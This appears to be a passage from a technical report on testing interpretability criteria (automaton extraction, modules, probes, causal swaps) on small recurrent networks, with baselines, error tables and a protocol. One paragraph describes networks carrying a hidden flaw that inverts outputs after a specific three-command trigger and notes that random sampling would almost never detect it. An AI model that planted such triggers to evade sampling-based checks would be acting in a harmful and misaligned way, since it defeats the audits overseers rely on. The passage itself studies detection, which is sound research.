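Anyone who reports a count of linear regions should say which definition they used. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use. In one of their examples, a network with six ReLU units has seven regions if one counts the different sets of active units, but three if one counts the different linear formulas.

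Counting regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. The proofs of these results do not automatically apply to an unrolled recurrent network, because all its layers share the same weights.

Each unit is either on or off at each step, so the number of possible patterns is at most 2 to the power of units times steps, which is 16 for M(2,2), 4,096 for M(4,3) and about 1.5 × 10^48 for M(16,10). Many of these patterns never occur, but ARC still considers it infeasible to check the regions of M(16,10) one by one.

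### What can only be sampled

For longer strings and larger networks, one has to draw examples at random. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* gives a formula for how many to draw when testing whether an extracted automaton agrees with a network:

n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

Here ε is the share of strings on which disagreement is tolerated, δ is the acceptable risk of passing an automaton that disagrees more often, and i is the number of automata proposed so far. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the first automaton must agree with the network on 369 random strings, and the tenth on 993. The number rises because each new proposal is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck.

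The same arithmetic applies to swaps, where the researcher samples both the inputs and the interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the network as deterministic, meaning that a given input and intervention always produce the same result. All the uncertainty comes from the sampling, so a sampled interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means little unless the researcher states how they chose the strings, steps and pairs.

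A guarantee of this kind covers only inputs drawn in the same way, and it still allows rare failures among them. Searching is a better way to find these failures than sampling. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) combined Angluin's L* algorithm with statistical checks and found misclassified strings faster than random sampling did. It often found families of such strings, because each pass around a loop in the proposed automaton yields a new counterexample.

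### Baselines and likely errors

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In one, a simple probe on a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

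The salmon result came from running thousands of tests without correcting for their number. The same correction removes some false findings about networks, but not effects that are well above chance yet no larger than in a random network. To rule those out, one needs a baseline network, which is an untrained, shuffled or otherwise altered network on which the test ought to fail. A trained network would score higher than all of 99 baseline networks by luck only 1 time in 100.

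A baseline network with random weights shows what the architecture provides without training, and a partly trained copy shows when the structure appeared. An untrained network can be a misleading baseline for compression. If its weights are small, its hidden states soon lose information about earlier input and cluster together, so extraction returns very few states. A better baseline is a network of the same design trained on the same strings with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise.

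| Criterion | Quantity to report | Baseline network | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller automaton | Number of states, with agreement between automaton and network | Trained on shuffled labels | Strings much longer than those used for extraction |
| Short program | Program bits plus error bits | Trained on shuffled labels | Longer strings, and hidden states as well as outputs |
| Modules | Q or normalised cut after rescaling the units, with the effect of each lesion | Same weights in shuffled order | Lesions on new inputs |
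| Human-given variable | Probe accuracy and selectivity | Untrained | Strings on which variables that usually go together come apart |
| Causal match | IIA for each value swapped, with ordinary accuracy and the score of a swap that has no effect | Untrained, with the same kind of map | Swaps at later steps and on longer strings |

Nobody has counted how often each criterion goes wrong in practice. Going by the cases in this report, these are the errors to expect first:

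| Criterion | Likely false positive | Likely false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller automaton | The automaton fits the sampled strings, and the network fails on others | The analyst allows too few clusters for a network with redundant states |
| Short program | The program matches the outputs and nothing inside the network | The search misses a program that exists |
| Modules | Units are near-copies of one another | The modules are directions, not groups of units |
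| Human-given variable | The network carries the variable but does not use it | The network stores the variable nonlinearly |
| Causal match | A flexible map does the work | The map is too simple, or the program is the wrong one |

### Networks whose structure is known

How far to trust a criterion depends on how often it passes networks that lack the structure and how often it fails networks that have it. Suppose half the networks in a collection are structured and the criterion passes 95% of those. If it also passes 5% of the others, a network that passes is 95% likely to be structured. If it passes 80% of the others, that likelihood is only 54%, up from 50% before the criterion was applied.

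Measuring these rates requires networks whose structure is already known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making them either by writing a program directly into the weights or by training a network to follow a program chosen in advance.

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues encoded automata in tanh networks in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023). Their networks have one unit for each pair of state and symbol. After each step, the unit for the automaton's previous state and the symbol it just read is close to 1, and all the others are close to -1. The recurrent weights determine the next state from this, and the input weights select the unit for the next symbol. Parity needs four units, and the hidden states form four clusters, although the minimal automaton has two states.

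The 16-unit network for two streams of bits is organized in much the same way. Networks of this kind are therefore good positive examples for the automaton criterion, but when the task has independent parts, they can serve as negative examples for modules and linear swaps.

Hand-written weights are tidier than trained ones, so Muškardin and colleagues added noise to the weights and retrained the networks until they were fully accurate, which gave 95 networks. They also trained networks from scratch on 59 regular languages and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They clustered the hidden states and called a clustering perfect if no cluster mixed two states of the minimal automaton.

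| Method | Perfect, trained from scratch | Perfect, hand-written and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, one cluster per automaton state | 4% | 3–4% |
| K-means, eight clusters per automaton state | 58% | 95% |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.5 | 27% | 84% |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 99% | 78% |
| Logistic regression, given the correct states | 91% | 97% |

(DBSCAN joins points that lie within a fixed radius of each other, and mean shift looks for peaks in their density.)

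The first row shows the risk of false negatives. A researcher who required exactly as many clusters as the minimal automaton has states would nearly always have found a mismatch, even though linear boundaries between the states existed in 91% of the networks. The 99% for mean shift is nearly meaningless, because the method sometimes returned over 1,400 clusters for about 2,500 hidden states. The gap between 84% and 27% for DBSCAN shows that a setting that works on hand-written networks may not work on ordinary ones.

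The clusters were cleanest in GRUs and most mixed in plain ReLU networks. Some of the failures may be correct results, since a network that is 80% accurate has not learned the automaton. Every network in the study had learned a regular language at least roughly, so the results don't include a false positive rate.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training, which trains a network to have a chosen causal structure. The researcher first decides which part of the network should stand for which variable of a program. Training then replaces that part's activations on one input with its activations on another, and adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the program's output after the corresponding swap. If the training loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction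 of the network.

Their smallest example reports whether two bits x1 and x2 are both 1. It has two linear units,

h1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2

h2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.5 x2

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1. All four answers are right. But when one swaps h1 as the first bit and h2 as the second, only 26 of the 32 possible swaps match the program, an IIA of 81.25%.

That score overstates the network's performance, because a swap with no effect would score 75%. Eight of the 32 swaps should give "true", and the network gets only two of those right, both with the same input as source and base. After a single training update, all 32 swaps succeed and the four ordinary answers have not changed. The two versions make a good test pair because any method that uses only the ordinary answers must give the same result for both.

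A larger experiment shows why the swaps need a held-out test. An image network was given images of four handwritten digits, and the top left digit indicated which of the other three to report. After ordinary training, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 88.8% on the training images but 20.6% on images with digits in unfamiliar positions. It also got every answer wrong on those new images. Interchange training raised the IIA on them to 94.9%.

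Interchange training does not always work so well. In a network with an LSTM that followed written commands on a grid, it left interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at about 5% for routes in new directions or of new lengths. A network trained this way is a known positive only for the kinds of swap where someone has confirmed that it succeeds.

The largest public collection comes from MLC@Home, a project that runs on volunteers' home computers. In *MLDS*, Clemens (2021) describes GRU networks that mimic five simple machines with eight on-off inputs and eight outputs. Each network has 4,364 parameters and four recurrent layers of 12 units, so its full hidden state is 48 numbers. The paper's dataset had 41,000 networks, with only 1,000 for the parity machine because those took much longer to train. MLC@Home now lists 50,000, with 10,000 for each machine, and a sample with 100 for each is a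 67-megabyte download.

One of the two companion sets contains larger LSTM networks trained on 100 random 16-state automata. The other repeats the five machines with a hidden flaw that makes the network invert its next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands. This flaw would be a severe test for any method that relies on sampling, because 369 random strings of length 100 would have about a 0.2% chance of containing the sequence if every step could take any of 256 inputs with equal probability.

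We know which automaton these networks imitate, but not how they imitate it. Error rates on them would therefore measure how reliably extraction recovers a known automaton and how often it misses the flaw. For modules and swaps, the collection could be used to measure how much the verdict varies among 10,000 networks with the same design and task.

Clemens tried to tell from the weights alone which machine a network imitates, without testing any of the four criteria. Several standard classifiers got this right 99% or 100% of the time. For some machines, it was also easy to tell flawed networks from sound ones, but the best classifier reached only 71% accuracy for parity and 55% for one other machine, so networks that behave differently can evidently have weights that are hard to tell apart.

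ARC publishes its hand-built networks for finding the second-largest of a set of real-valued inputs alongside the trained ones. The hand-built networks would be a natural first test of any method thought to explain M(16,10).

Studies have measured error rates for clustering on known automata and reported scattered results for probes and swaps on random networks. No published study appears to have applied all four criteria to a single collection of both structured and unstructured networks. The materials for such a study exist, and it would take little compute on networks this small.

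### A protocol for one network

The following steps suit a network that reads bits and has up to a few dozen units. The program, the variables and the kinds of map to try should be written down before starting, because choosing them afterwards makes it easy to find something. Running the steps on the two networks for two streams of bits helps check the procedure. The four-unit network should pass the tests for modules and linear swaps, and the 16-unit network should fail both. If they don't, the procedure contains a mistake.

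1. Measure accuracy on all 2,047 strings of up to ten bits, and on 1,000 random strings each of lengths 100 and 1,000. If the network does no better than guessing on the long strings, it has not learned an algorithm that works at every length, and the remaining steps can only describe how it handles short ones.

2. Search for reached states. If the search ends, minimise the automaton, which is then exact. If it does not end, merge states that lie within a small distance of each other, and repeat with a distance ten times larger and ten times smaller. A number of states that keeps growing with the length of the strings, even after minimisation, counts against a finite automaton. It may still point to a counter, so try a short program before giving up on compression.

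3. Compare the automaton or program with the network on at least 369 new strings, much longer than any used to build it. Then add a little noise to the hidden state at every step and compare again. Disagreement on the new strings counts against compression, and disagreement only with noise means that the automaton describes the network under ideal conditions.

4. Make the baseline networks: 99 with shuffled weights, 99 untrained, and ten trained on shuffled labels. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the last ten. If extraction gives automata that are just as small and accurate for them, the small automaton in step 2 is no evidence of structure.

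5. If the task has more than one part, rescale the units, look for groups, and silence each group in turn. A score within the range of the 99 shuffled networks counts against modules, and so does a lesion that damages every output. Repeat the test with directions in the hidden state before concluding that the network has no modules.

6. Fit a linear probe for each variable on half of the short strings and test it on longer ones. Then replace each hidden state with the average for its combination of variables and let the network continue. It counts against a variable if the untrained networks score as well. If the outputs go wrong after the replacement, the list of variables is incomplete or the network combines them in some other way.

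7. Choose a program with at least two variables, because swapping the whole hidden state tests nothing. Fit a rotation first and a general linear map only if the rotation fails, then test both on new pairs and at later steps. An IIA no higher than that of a swap with no effect counts against the program, as does an equally high score on the untrained networks. Look separately at the swaps that should change the output, since a good average can hide failure on exactly those.

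8. Train the network again from at least five other starting points and repeat the steps that it passed. If the verdict changes from run to run, the structure belongs to that one network and not to the task or the training method.
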